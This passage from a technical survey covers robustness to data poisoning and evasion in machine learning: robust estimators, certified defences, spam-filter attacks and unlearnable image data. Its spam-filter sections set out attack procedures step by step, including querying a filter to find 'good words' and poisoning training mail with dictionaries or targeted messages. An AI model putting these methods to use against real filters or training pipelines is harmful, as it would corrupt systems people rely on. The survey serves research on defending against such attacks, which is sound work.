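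The theorem's bound is η(1.5) = 1 + 3 × 0.80 + 2.25, or about 5.64, more than twice the true worst case of 2.40. The first use of the triangle inequality raises 2.40 to 3.60, the robust loss at radius 1 around the shifted data, and the second raises it to 5.64.

The example also shows that the definition's benchmark is demanding. It compares the learner with someone who knows P and achieves 2.05, although nobody who sees only the shifted data can guarantee better than 2.40. If δ_test is zero and some rule predicts clean data perfectly, the benchmark is zero, and no learner with corrupted data can stay within a multiple of it. Awasthi and colleagues therefore also define a weaker benchmark, the best guarantee available to someone who sees only the corrupted distribution. They focus on the first because efficient algorithms are harder to design for the second.

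### Between the average and the median

The squared term in the robust loss is smallest at the mean, and the absolute-value term is smallest at the median. In N(0, 1) the two coincide, but in skewed data the best hedge lies between them. Setting the slope of the robust loss at radius r to zero gives

w = average − r × (share of the data below w − share above w).

For the parcel weighings 9, 10, 10, 10 and 1,000, the average is 207.8 and the median is 10. With r = 1, the hedged estimate is 207.8 − 0.6 = 207.2. The bracket never exceeds 1 in size, so the estimate always stays within r of the average. Hedging against small movements therefore gives almost no protection against a forged value.

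With several coordinates and a limit of δ_test on each, the problem splits into one such calculation per coordinate. Using the radius r = δ_train + δ_test from the theorem, Awasthi and colleagues show that a polynomial number of observations brings the robust loss within a constant factor of the best possible, provided δ_train is at most a certain fraction of δ_test.

### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y from inputs x₁, …, x_d by the sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d. An attacker who can move each input by up to δ_test can change this prediction by δ_test‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is again the sum of the absolute coefficients. Awasthi and colleagues let the attacker move y by δ_test too. The largest possible error is then |y − w·x| + δ_test(‖w‖₁ + 1), and the robust loss is

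E(y − w·x)² + 2δ_test(‖w‖₁ + 1)·E|y − w·x| + δ_test²(‖w‖₁ + 1)².

The first term is the clean error, and the other two penalise large coefficients. Suppose the inputs are independent draws from N(0, 1), one has a true coefficient of 1, another hundred have true coefficients of 0.05, and y contains noise with variance 1. With δ_test = 0.1, using the true coefficients gives a clean error of 1 and a robust loss of 2.61. Setting the hundred small coefficients to zero raises the clean error to 1.25 but lowers the robust loss to 1.65.

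The penalty resembles that of the lasso, an older and widely used method that minimises the squared error plus a multiple of ‖w‖₁ and usually sets many coefficients to zero. Suppose instead that the attacker has a different budget and may alter the n recorded values of each input by a vector of length up to δ_train√n. By the triangle inequality, the root mean square error on the altered sample is at most the original one plus δ_train‖w‖₁. The attacker reaches this limit by making every alteration parallel to the vector of prediction errors. Minimising the worst case under this budget therefore gives exactly the same coefficients as the lasso with a suitable penalty. In the formula for the joint definition, the penalty also grows with the average absolute error, so it is larger when the data are noisier.

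This kind of hedge can undo poisoning. Suppose y follows N(0, 1) and is unrelated to 400 independent inputs, each also N(0, 1). The attacker adds 0.1 to all 400 inputs of a training example if its y is positive and subtracts 0.1 if it is negative. In a very large sample, ordinary least squares then gives each input a coefficient of about 0.016, and together the inputs seem to explain 51 per cent of the variance of y. On clean data, the average squared error of these predictions is 1.10, worse than the 1 from always predicting zero.

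Now suppose the analyst minimizes the worst-case error over all distributions that can be reached by moving the inputs by up to 0.1. These include the clean distribution, on which the error is above 1 unless every coefficient is zero. With every coefficient at zero, the error is exactly 1 however the attacker moves the inputs. The analyst therefore sets every coefficient to zero, which removes the false relationship, although the method was designed for altered test inputs.

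To protect against evasion as well, Awasthi and colleagues optimise for the worst case within the radius δ_train + δ_test. The resulting objective is convex, so standard methods minimise it efficiently. As for the mean, there is a constant-factor guarantee from polynomially many observations if δ_train is small enough compared with δ_test.

### A few forgeries among many small movements

An estimator needs one property to resist forged data points and another to resist small shifts in the data. For an M-estimator, where ψ determines each point's pull on the estimate, *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) calls for ψ to be bounded to limit the effect of outliers and to change at a limited rate to limit the effect of sensor bias. Huber's clipped ψ meets both conditions.

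When every reading moves only a little, ordinary averaging methods can be optimal even for harder problems than estimating the mean. *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* studies how to estimate the height of a density curve at one point. Edgar Dobriban found the best possible rate with substantial help from the language model GPT-5 Pro. If the slope of a one-dimensional density changes at a limited rate and the root mean square movement is a, the squared error with n readings is of order max(n^(−4/5), a^(8/7)). For a = 0.01, ignoring constants, having more than about 700 readings no longer reduces the error. Ordinary smoothing, which counts the readings in a window around the point, achieves this rate if the analyst widens the window to suit a, but gross corruption can ruin such a method.

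If only the average movement is limited, moving one point in 10,000 by a distance of 1,000 shifts the average by at most 0.1 but adds about 100 to the variance in that direction. Zhu and colleagues study this attack on variances and regression. If a is now the average movement and the clean data have bounded fourth moments, they estimate the average squared value in every direction with an error of order a^(2/3). For regression with bounded coefficients and suitable tails, the excess loss is of order √a when a is small. The proofs use a midpoint between two nearby distributions, which can be obtained from either one by shrinking its values towards their average. This midpoint has the same role as the overlap between distributions under total variation.

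Zhu and colleagues treat the two kinds of corruption one at a time. In *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) let the attacker replace a fraction ε of the sample and also move the remaining points by an average distance a. Neither of the usual estimators has a proven guarantee here. The replaced points ruin the average, and the filter's guarantee requires the genuine points to have bounded variance, a condition the attacker can break by moving a few of them far enough.

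The solution is to treat the share τ of points that moved farthest as forgeries. If the average movement is at most a, each remaining point moved by at most a/τ, so their average squared movement is at most a × a/τ. For a = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, this bound is 0.2. The remaining points therefore have bounded variance again, but 5 per cent more of the data is treated as forged.

With this argument, Nietert and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can estimate the mean with an error of order √ε + a when the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction. The term a is unavoidable, since the attacker can move every point by a in the same direction. Their main algorithm recovers the whole distribution, not just its mean. The analyst can then choose the decision that has the best worst-case performance over distributions near the recovered one. This combines removing suspicious points with distributionally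 robust optimization. They evaluate the decision on clean data, so the result covers poisoning but not evasion.

For Gaussian data the error should be smaller, of order ε + a up to logarithms. Nietert and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm could reach this error and suspected a computational obstacle. Later that year Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, proved that an efficient algorithm can reach it. Existing methods such as the filter work once the analyst raises one tolerance setting to allow for a. They work because the sample still contains a large subset with a stable mean and variance, even after the movements have made the overall variance very large.

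Pittas and Pensia also allow a stronger attacker, who must keep the average movement below a along each direction but can move points farther in total. In 400 dimensions, adding independent N(0, 0.1²) noise to every coordinate moves each point by a total of about 2, but by only 0.08 on average along any fixed direction. The error is still of order ε√log(1/ε) + a for Gaussian data with known covariance I. For ε = 0.05 and a = 0.1, leaving out constants and sampling noise, the errors from the two kinds of corruption add up to about 0.19, or to 0.32 if the analyst knows only that the variance is bounded.

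*Wasserstein Filtering* (2026) considers gross corruption alone and aims to recover the whole distribution. It finds that earlier iterative filters have strong guarantees but practical limitations.

Awasthi and colleagues give an algorithm for linear classification with Gaussian inputs that handles forged training examples and small changes to both training and test inputs at once. As in the Gaussian problem, a weight vector w of length 1 can have low robust loss only if ‖w‖₁ is small, so most of its weight must be on a few coordinates. The algorithm searches only among such vectors and reweights the training examples until their variance in these directions is small. It tolerates a share of forged examples up to a constant fraction of the clean error of the best robust rule.

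### Both attacks on a neural network

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, developed a training method to defend against the combined attack. The analyst chooses the share ε of training examples that may be forged, the set of alterations permitted to each test input, and an allowance for sampling error. Training then minimises the largest expected loss over all test distributions compatible with these three settings. The underlying distance between distributions resembles the Prokhorov distance that Hampel used, but has separate limits for the share of forged points and how far points can move.

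Each training step has three parts:

1. For every example in a small batch, the program searches for the permitted alteration that raises the loss most, as in adversarial training.
2. It gives more weight to altered examples with a high loss, and transfers up to a share ε of the total weight to the worst point of all.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss.

When ε and the sampling allowance are both zero, the method is ordinary adversarial training. Bennouna and colleagues prove that the training loss is an upper bound on the test loss under attack, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the sample size. On CIFAR-10, the method took about 6 per cent longer than adversarial training.

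The second part of the step does the opposite of the filter by adding weight to the examples that fit worst, which may well be the forged ones. The upper bound remains valid, but it may be far above the loss a better method would achieve. Nietert and colleagues point out that this line of work lacks an analysis of whether its errors are the smallest possible.

Bennouna and colleagues compared the method with defences against each attack alone. In the table, the first two columns of results come from networks trained on uncorrupted labels. For the last two, they trained on a random quarter of the data and flipped 10 per cent of the labels at random. The test attack could change a picture by a vector of length at most 0.1. The figures are average error rates over ten trials.

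| Training method | Clean | Evasion | Poisoning, small sample | Both, small sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 9.4% | 35.4% | 28.8% | 52.2% |
| **Adversarial training** | 10.6% | 20.2% | 30.1% | 40.6% |
| **Hedge against forged examples only** | 9.8% | 40.8% | 25.3% | 50.6% |
| **Vote among networks trained on separate parts of the data** | 15.6% | 39.2% | 35.4% | 49.6% |
| **Adversarial training combined with the vote** | 18.6% | 27.8% | 37.0% | 45.2% |
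| **Combined loss** | 9.0% | 18.5% | 25.3% | 36.6% |

Adversarial training involves the same trade-off as the regression example. It raises the clean error by about one percentage point and lowers the error under evasion by 15 points. With flipped labels, it does slightly worse than ordinary training. The hedge against forged examples helps with flipped labels but raises the error under evasion by about 5 points. Adding the vote to adversarial training makes it worse in every column, including the one where both attacks occur.

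The combined loss has the lowest error throughout, but the comparison favours it somewhat because it includes adversarial training and the hedge against forgeries as special cases, and because Bennouna and colleagues used held-out data to choose its settings separately for each kind of corruption. Randomly flipped labels are also a mild form of poisoning compared with examples an attacker has chosen to do damage.

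### Principal components when every training point has moved

Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which data vary most and describes each point by its position along them. Analysts often apply it before other methods, so its errors affect every later step. In *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019) look for directions that describe the data well and also withstand small changes to both the training data and the test inputs.

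If an attacker moves each coordinate of a point by up to δ_test, the point's description moves by at most κδ_test, where κ depends only on the chosen directions. For a single direction v of length 1, κ equals ‖v‖₁, so it is 1 if v points along one coordinate and √d if v is spread evenly over all d coordinates. In 400 dimensions, moving each coordinate by 0.1 can shift the description by 0.1 in the first case and by 2 in the second.

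The same κ limits the damage when an attacker moves every training point. Suppose the clean points have length 1 in a million dimensions, directions with κ = 4 describe them almost perfectly, and δ_train = 0.01. The attacker can move each point a total distance of 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10, ten times its own length. An efficient algorithm can still find directions that have κ of the same order and fail to capture only a share of the clean data of order κδ_train, or about 4 per cent before constants. It first removes noise from the data by solving a convex problem, then searches for directions with a small κ. Unlike in ordinary principal component analysis, finding the best such directions is computationally intractable, so the algorithm finds them only to within constant factors.

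Awasthi, Chen and Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Estimating Principal Components under Adversarial Perturbations*, show that κ is the right measure for Gaussian data. They first consider estimating the mean μ. If μ could be anything, no estimator can correct a shift common to all the training points. If most coordinates of μ are close to zero, an efficient estimator can achieve a squared error of order δ_train‖μ‖₁. For δ_train = 0.1, that is about 0.2 when one coordinate of the mean is 2 and the rest are zero, but 4 when all 400 coordinates are 0.1. The first mean was also far more robust to test-time perturbations of this size.

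For a single principal direction that stands out clearly from the rest, the squared error is of order κδ_train even with unlimited data. Over a broad range of radii, an attacker can force an error of this size, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the true direction is. This is stronger than the usual lower bound, which only has to hold for the hardest case. The efficient algorithm needs a sample that grows like κ⁴, while growth like κ² would be enough with unlimited computing time. No efficient algorithm can match that κ² rate if a well-known conjecture about finding hidden groups in random networks is true.

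How much this helps depends on whether real data have directions with a small κ. The 2019 paper tests this on CIFAR-10 pictures, after a standard transformation into wave patterns. For each colour, 200 directions capture more than 99 per cent of the signal in 1,024 numbers, with κ between 19 and 21. The largest possible κ is 32, so small changes to a picture can shift these descriptions about two thirds as far as in the worst case.

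## A spam filter attacked through its training mail and through the message itself

Spammers write the messages that a spam filter classifies, and since most filters learn from recent mail, spammers also write some of its training examples. Researchers in computer security therefore had to distinguish early on between attacks through the training mail and attacks through the message itself.

### Causative and exploratory attacks

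Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on learning systems by three properties:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished system, for example to find inputs it gets wrong.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful items past the system. An availability attack causes so many errors that people stop using it.
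- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a few, and an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class.

Causative attacks are now better known as poisoning, as in the title of *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). Exploratory attacks include evasion, but also probing that only gathers information.

People who built spam filters classified attacks by the attacker's goal rather than by stage. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) distinguishes attacks that get spam delivered from attacks that make a filter block legitimate mail. It also describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. The filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam, fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another. The added words were in both the training and the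 test messages, so these figures do not separate the effects of poisoning and evasion.

Barreno and colleagues also calculated the cost of a causative attack on a simple detector. The detector accepts any point within a distance R of the average of its training data, and retrains only on points it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a harmful point outside this sphere, so he places forgeries on the edge of the sphere nearest to that point. In a single round of training, the average can never move farther than R. With repeated retraining the sphere moves, its edge moves with it, and there is no such limit. Starting from N genuine points, a shift of D radii takes at least

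N(exp(D) − 1)

forgeries. For N = 1,000 that is about 105 for a tenth of a radius, 1,720 for one radius and 19,100 for three. The calculation assumes that no new genuine data arrive in the meantime.

### Good words in the message

Many early filters added up a weight for each word in a message and blocked the message if the total exceeded a threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word that occurs in 1 per cent of spam and 4 per cent of legitimate mail has a weight of log(1/4), or about −1.4. If a message scores 10 points above the threshold, a spammer can get it delivered by appending eight such words.

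Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tested this attack on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which chooses its weights to separate the two classes directly. They trained both on about half a million messages that Hotmail users labelled, and set the thresholds so each filter blocked 10 per cent of legitimate mail.

Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained them. Adding the most frequent words in ordinary English worked, but a typical blocked message needed about 850 to 2,100 of them. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. With the best list for each filter, adding 112 words got half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter, and adding 149 got half past the other filter.

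A spammer who can send test messages to the filter needs only about 30 words. He finds them as follows:

1. He starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks.
2. He changes the accepted message into the blocked one, a word at a time, until the filter blocks it. The result is now only just over the threshold.
3. He adds each word in a dictionary to this message in turn. Any word that gets it accepted is a good word.

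Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter let through 31 per cent less spam than the naive Bayes filter. But its most negatively weighted word alone supplied 63 per cent of the weight needed to disguise a typical blocked message, compared with 13 per cent for naive Bayes. As with the two Gaussian groups, a lower error rate on unaltered data did not make evasion harder.

In preliminary tests, Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was an effective defence, especially when they gave the newest messages extra weight. Words that spammers have recently borrowed then stop counting as signs of legitimate mail. But retraining on recent mail also lets outsiders regularly add messages to the training set.

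### A dictionary in the training mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, through its training mail. They sent it messages that contained an entire dictionary. The attack works even if every forged message is correctly labeled as spam, because the filter then learns to associate ordinary words with spam.

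SpamBayes gives each word a score of

s/(s + h),

where s is the share of spam that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate mail that contains it. (It also pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value, which the following figures leave out.) Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in 5 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 0.09, a sign of legitimate mail. After 101 dictionary messages it is 0.68, a sign of spam. A word that occurs in 100 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.16. The attack therefore does most of its damage through less common words.

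Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on training sets of 10,000 real messages. When 1 per cent of the training messages were attack messages containing 90,000 words common in online newsgroups, SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. The attack hardly changed how the filter classified spam. But users who keep losing legitimate messages will search their spam folders or turn the filter off, so they see the spam anyway.

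The figure of 1 per cent understates the size of the attack. When forged mail made up 2 per cent of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the genuine mail, or about 86 per cent of the words in the training set. An administrator who looked at message length would notice the attack.

A targeted attack is harder to spot. A company that wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid can send the customer spam containing the competitor's name, its products and other words likely to appear in the bid. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such messages to an inbox of 5,000. Guessing 30 per cent of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60 per cent of cases, although they tried only 20 targets.

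They also tested a defence that measures the effect of each training message. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspect one, compares the results on 50 others, and repeats this five times. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between the two values caught all the dictionary messages and no others. The defence failed against the targeted attack because that attack is aimed at a future message, which is not among the 50.

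### The limit on malicious examples

A better filter could not remove the danger entirely. In 1985 Leslie Valiant, who had introduced PAC learning a year earlier, extended the theory to malicious noise. Malicious noise is mixture contamination of labelled data, except that the attacker may choose each forged input and its label after seeing what the learner has received so far. Valiant's algorithms tolerated only low rates of such noise, and he suspected that no algorithm could do much better.

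Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), confirmed this. To guarantee an error below e on every clean distribution, a learner needs

ε < e/(1 + e).

The limit applies to every nontrivial learning problem, regardless of computing time or sample size. Kearns and Li prove it for positive and negative examples drawn from separate sources, while *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) proves it for a single source. The argument resembles the one about the rare group in the Gaussian problem, and the example of a newsletter shows where the formula comes from.

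Suppose one newsletter makes up 10 per cent of all mail, and the filter has to learn whether users consider it spam. Among 1,000 genuine training messages, 100 are copies of the newsletter with the correct label. An attacker adds 100 more copies with the opposite label, so he controls 100 of 1,100 messages, or 1/11. The training set now has 100 copies with each label, whichever label is correct, so the analyst cannot tell from it which one is. If the filter learns the wrong label, its error is 10 per cent. If the newsletter's share of genuine mail is e, the attacker succeeds once the forged share of the training set, ε, equals the share of correctly labelled copies, (1 − ε)e, which gives ε = e/(1 + e).

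Random mistakes do much less harm. If each label is wrong with probability 0.4, about 60 of every 100 newsletters are still labeled correctly, and a large enough sample shows which label is more common. Kearns and Li cite earlier work by Angluin and Laird in which, for some kinds of rules, efficient algorithms tolerate random label errors at any rate below one half.

A learner that uses examples of only one class is especially vulnerable to malicious noise. For example, a rule might accept an input if it has every feature on a list drawn from 101 yes-or-no features. Kearns and Li prove that learning such a rule from positive examples alone, with an error of 10 per cent, is possible only if less than 0.1 per cent of the examples are malicious.

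Even below the limit, a learner needs many more examples as the malicious share approaches it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that when the share is Δ below the limit of e/(1 + e), the learner needs on the order of e/Δ² + D/Δ examples, where D (the VC dimension) measures how rich the class of possible rules is. For e = 0.1 and Δ = 0.001, the first term alone is 100,000.

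The limit also assumes that the filter always gives the same answer to the same input. If it instead flips a coin for the newsletter, its error is 5 per cent whichever label is correct. Kearns and Li remark that their results extend to such randomised rules, but this example shows that the exact threshold does not. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, determined how much randomness can help. For an attacker with ε = 0.05, the smallest errors that a learner can guarantee, given enough data, are:

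| Attacker | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious noise** | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| **Adaptive contamination** | 10% | 7.5% |
| **Adaptive contamination, known distribution of inputs** | 10% | 5% |

Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, call adaptive contamination "nasty noise", as learning theorists do. For fixed answers, choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the corrupted training set is already optimal. Blanc's method for malicious noise combines several such rules, and it is efficient only if the analyst can find them efficiently. He also points out that the lower bound for fixed answers depends on a single input that keeps recurring, like the newsletter. When no input makes up a noticeable share of the data, fixed rules can match the randomised ones.

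### Removing outliers before training

A common defence deletes training points that look unusual and trains on the rest. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang developed a way to bound the damage that any attack can do to such a defence in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). The attacker adds εn forged points to n genuine ones, so ε here is slightly larger than the forged share of the combined training set.

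The bound comes from three observations about the loss the classifier minimises in training:

1. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the genuine points is at most its loss on the genuine and forged points together.
2. Training minimises that combined loss, so any other model θ has a combined loss at least as large.
3. For a fixed θ, the worst attack repeats the one point with the highest loss among those that pass the outlier test.

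The trained model's average loss on genuine data is therefore at most

(average loss of θ on genuine data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point that passes the test),

and the analyst can search for the θ that makes this smallest. As a certificate for new data, the bound is approximate. It assumes that the loss on genuine training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the outlier test removes few important genuine points.

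Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defence an unrealistic advantage, the true centre of each class. On handwritten 1s and 7s and on pictures of dogs and fish, the error stayed at or below 4 per cent under every attack they tried, even when the forged points numbered 30 per cent of the genuine ones. The certified limits on the error were 7 and 10 per cent. On film reviews from the website IMDB, forged points numbering 3 per cent of the genuine ones raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. Each review is represented by a very large number of word counts, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gives an attacker many ways to disguise forged points.

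In practice an analyst has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify a limit on the error for both sets of pictures when up to 5 per cent of the points were forged. With 30 per cent forged, the attacker shifted the estimated centres and raised the error on the handwritten digits to 40 per cent, far above the 7 per cent certified for known centres.

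### Why checking each point separately fails

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), the same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, designed attacks to get past outlier removal. They trained a linear classifier on 4,137 messages from the Enron spam collection, each described by 5,116 word counts. Adding about 124 forged messages, 3 per cent of the number of genuine ones, raised its error from 3 to 24 per cent. On the film reviews, the error rose from 12 to 29 per cent. The defence discarded the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class, which was more than the number of forgeries. The attacks worked against five ways of measuring suspicion, while older attacks, which were not designed to evade such defences, failed.

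Three of the five tests are easy to fool with forgeries that lie close together:

- One test removes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. In a clump of half a dozen forgeries, each has five close neighbours.
- Another trains a model on all the data and removes the points it fits badly. A clump gives the model a strong reason to fit it.
- A third finds the few directions that account for most of the data and removes points that lie far outside them. A large enough clump can become one of those directions.

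The third test is nearly the opposite of the spectral filter from the section on means in many dimensions, which treats points far out along the direction of greatest variance as suspect.

The two remaining tests measure a message's distance to the centre of a class, either in every direction or only along the line between the two centres. Clumping the forgeries does not help the attacker pass these tests, because a few forgeries hardly move the centres. Instead, he calculates which permitted positions do the most harm. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a fixed outlier test of a suitable shape, two distinct points, one for each class, can produce any result that a more varied attack could. The attacker can therefore clump his forgeries without weakening the attack, adding a little random variation so that they are not exact duplicates.

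All five tests have the same weakness as the length check in 400 dimensions. Each must accept deviations as large as those of genuine points, but the classifier responds to their sum, which is large when 124 of them point in the same direction.

The malicious-noise limit does not explain an error of 24 per cent. Suppose some linear rule misclassifies 3 per cent of the genuine training messages. The forgeries equal another 3 per cent of the genuine messages, so even if the rule gets all of them wrong, its mistakes total only 6 per cent of that number. The rule with the fewest mistakes on the poisoned data can do no worse, so it misclassifies at most 6 per cent of the genuine training messages. But finding that rule is computationally hard, so Koh and colleagues' classifier, like most, minimises a loss that grows with a mistake's distance from the boundary. A few forgeries far on the wrong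 side can then outweigh many genuine messages.

Barreno and colleagues suggested regularization, a penalty on large weights, as a defence against causative attacks. Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty can make these attacks more damaging, because the model becomes less able to fit the forged points, so they continue to influence its weights.

The attacks assume an opponent who knows the genuine training data, the test data and the defence, and they do not work on every dataset. According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s resists known attacks at 3 per cent poisoning without outlier removal, and at 10 per cent with it. Outlier removal helps mainly by limiting how far forged examples can lie along the direction that the clean classifier uses to separate the classes.

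### Certificates for one attack at a time

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot rule out a better one. A certificate can, but only for the kind of change it covers.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes Deep Partition Aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi that uses a vote to certify predictions against poisoning. The analyst divides the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and reports the answer that most models give. A fixed function of each example's content determines its part, so adding or removing one example affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

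Suppose an analyst divides 10,000 messages into 50 parts of about 200 and trains a filter on each. For one new message, 36 filters vote "spam" and 14 vote "legitimate". Adding or removing one training message can switch at most one vote from "spam" to "legitimate", which narrows the gap of 22 by 2. After 11 such changes, the vote could be tied at 25 to 25. If ties count as spam, the answer is therefore guaranteed to stay "spam" after any 11 additions or removals. Replacing a message counts as two changes, so the certificate covers five replacements. Nelson and colleagues' attack used 101 dictionary messages, far more than the certificate covers.

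The certificate applies only to this exact message. If the spammer appends 30 good words, all 50 filters receive the altered text. Because the filters learned from similar mail, the same words may well make most of them classify the message as legitimate, and all 36 votes for "spam" could change without any change to the training data.

Randomised smoothing certifies predictions against small movements of the test input. The analyst adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number that describes the input, does this many times, and reports the most common answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the answer "spam". If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, that probability is still at least

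Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the bell curve to its left. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. "Spam" keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, so the certified radius is

δ_test = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. (In practice the analyst estimates p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.)

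A radius suited to faint noise in pictures may be useless for email. If the input is a list of word counts, adding one new word moves it by 1, and adding 30 different new words moves it by √30, or about 5.5. For the radius to cover 30 words at p = 0.9, σ would have to be about 4.3, and noise that large would obscure most word counts.

Smoothing also gives no protection against poisoning, since it takes the trained filter as given. Suppose poisoned training mail makes a filter label 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a legitimate message as spam. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 1.16, larger than before. The certificate is still valid, but it means that no perturbation smaller than this radius will change the smoothed filter's wrong label.

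An analyst can also apply randomised smoothing to the training data. Wang and colleagues cite work that uses it to certify models against flipped training labels and backdoors. The certificate depends on which data receive the noise.

The two kinds of certificate can be combined. Suppose the analyst smooths each of the 50 filters, and 30 of the 36 votes for "spam" have a certified radius of at least 0.64. If an attacker moves the message by less than that, at least 30 votes for "spam" remain, against at most 20. With this gap of 10, the answer also withstands up to five changes to the training set, compared with 11 when the attacker leaves the message alone.

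### The lethal dose conjecture

Splitting the data into more parts gives more votes, but each model learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues conjecture that this trade-off is general, and that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input reliably, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N.

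The intuition is that if N/n of the N examples are forged, a random selection of n examples will contain about one forgery. Under the conjecture, a filter that needs 200 messages can tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned messages in 10,000, or 5,000 in a million. The 11 changes in the example above are within a factor of five of the 50. If the conjecture is true, voting over separate parts is close to the best possible defence, and improving it requires models that learn from less data.

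Wang and colleagues tested this last prediction on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign pictures. They added altered copies of the training pictures. The models then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and between a quarter and a third as much on GTSRB. The analysts could therefore split the data into correspondingly more parts. At similar accuracy, the number of poisoned examples that the vote could certifiably withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB. These tests support the advice to look for data-efficient models, but they cannot show that no better defence exists.

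Proofs of the upper limit cover a few idealised tasks. In one, each of k kinds of input has its own label, and the learner only has to learn which label goes with which kind. It needs on the order of k clean examples, and an attacker can defeat any reasonable learner by changing on the order of N/k training examples. In another, the labels of m different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise them, and the same results hold with m in place of k.

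The evidence is less complete for Gaussian groups. Let g be how much farther the input is from the second-nearest group centre than from the nearest, and let Δ be the total variation distance between two normal distributions whose centres are g apart. Wang and colleagues prove that, with k groups, a learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ clean examples, and an attacker needs to change at most on the order of NΔ/k examples. These results match the conjecture only if k/Δ clean examples are also enough, which the lower bound does not show.

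Suppose 55 per cent of users label a certain newsletter "spam". A majority vote among about 270 labels gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, so with a million labels the conjecture allows on the order of 3,700 poisoned ones. Yet an attacker would have to add about 100,000 opposite labels to overturn the majority. If only 50.5 per cent of users say "spam", the figures are about 37 and 10,000. The ratio between the two figures keeps growing as the majority shrinks, so no constant factor can correct the conjecture. For tasks with labels this noisy, it underestimates how much poisoning a learner can withstand.

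## Image classifiers trained on slightly altered pictures

Someone who publishes a collection of pictures can alter every one of them, whereas a spammer can forge only part of a filter's training mail. The publisher may do so in self-defence. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that a company took more than three billion pictures of faces without permission to build a face recognition system. If people could alter their photographs imperceptibly, but in a way that made a network trained on them fail on ordinary photographs, the company would gain nothing by taking them. A saboteur could do the same to a competitor's training data.

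*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) lists "unlearnable examples", "delusive attacks", "availability attacks" and "generalization attacks" as names for this kind of poisoning. Every label stays correct, and every picture changes by at most a small radius δ_train. Most experiments limit the change to each pixel's colour values, which run from 0 to 255, and a typical radius is 8/255, or eight steps. The W∞ distance from the clean data is then tiny, although the total variation distance can reach its maximum of 1. Removing the altered pictures is not a defence, because it would leave no training data.

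### Fragile features

A network learns any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. Many useful patterns are so faint that a small change to the picture can reverse them. Researchers call these patterns non-robust features.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) explains the attack with two Gaussian groups, labelled +1 and −1. Suppose one strong feature has mean 1 in the first group and −1 in the second, while 40,000 fragile features have means of 0.01 and −0.01. Every feature has standard deviation 1. The best rule weights each feature in proportion to its mean and misclassifies 1.3 per cent of unaltered inputs. Using the strong feature alone would misclassify 15.9 per cent, so the fragile features supply much of the accuracy.

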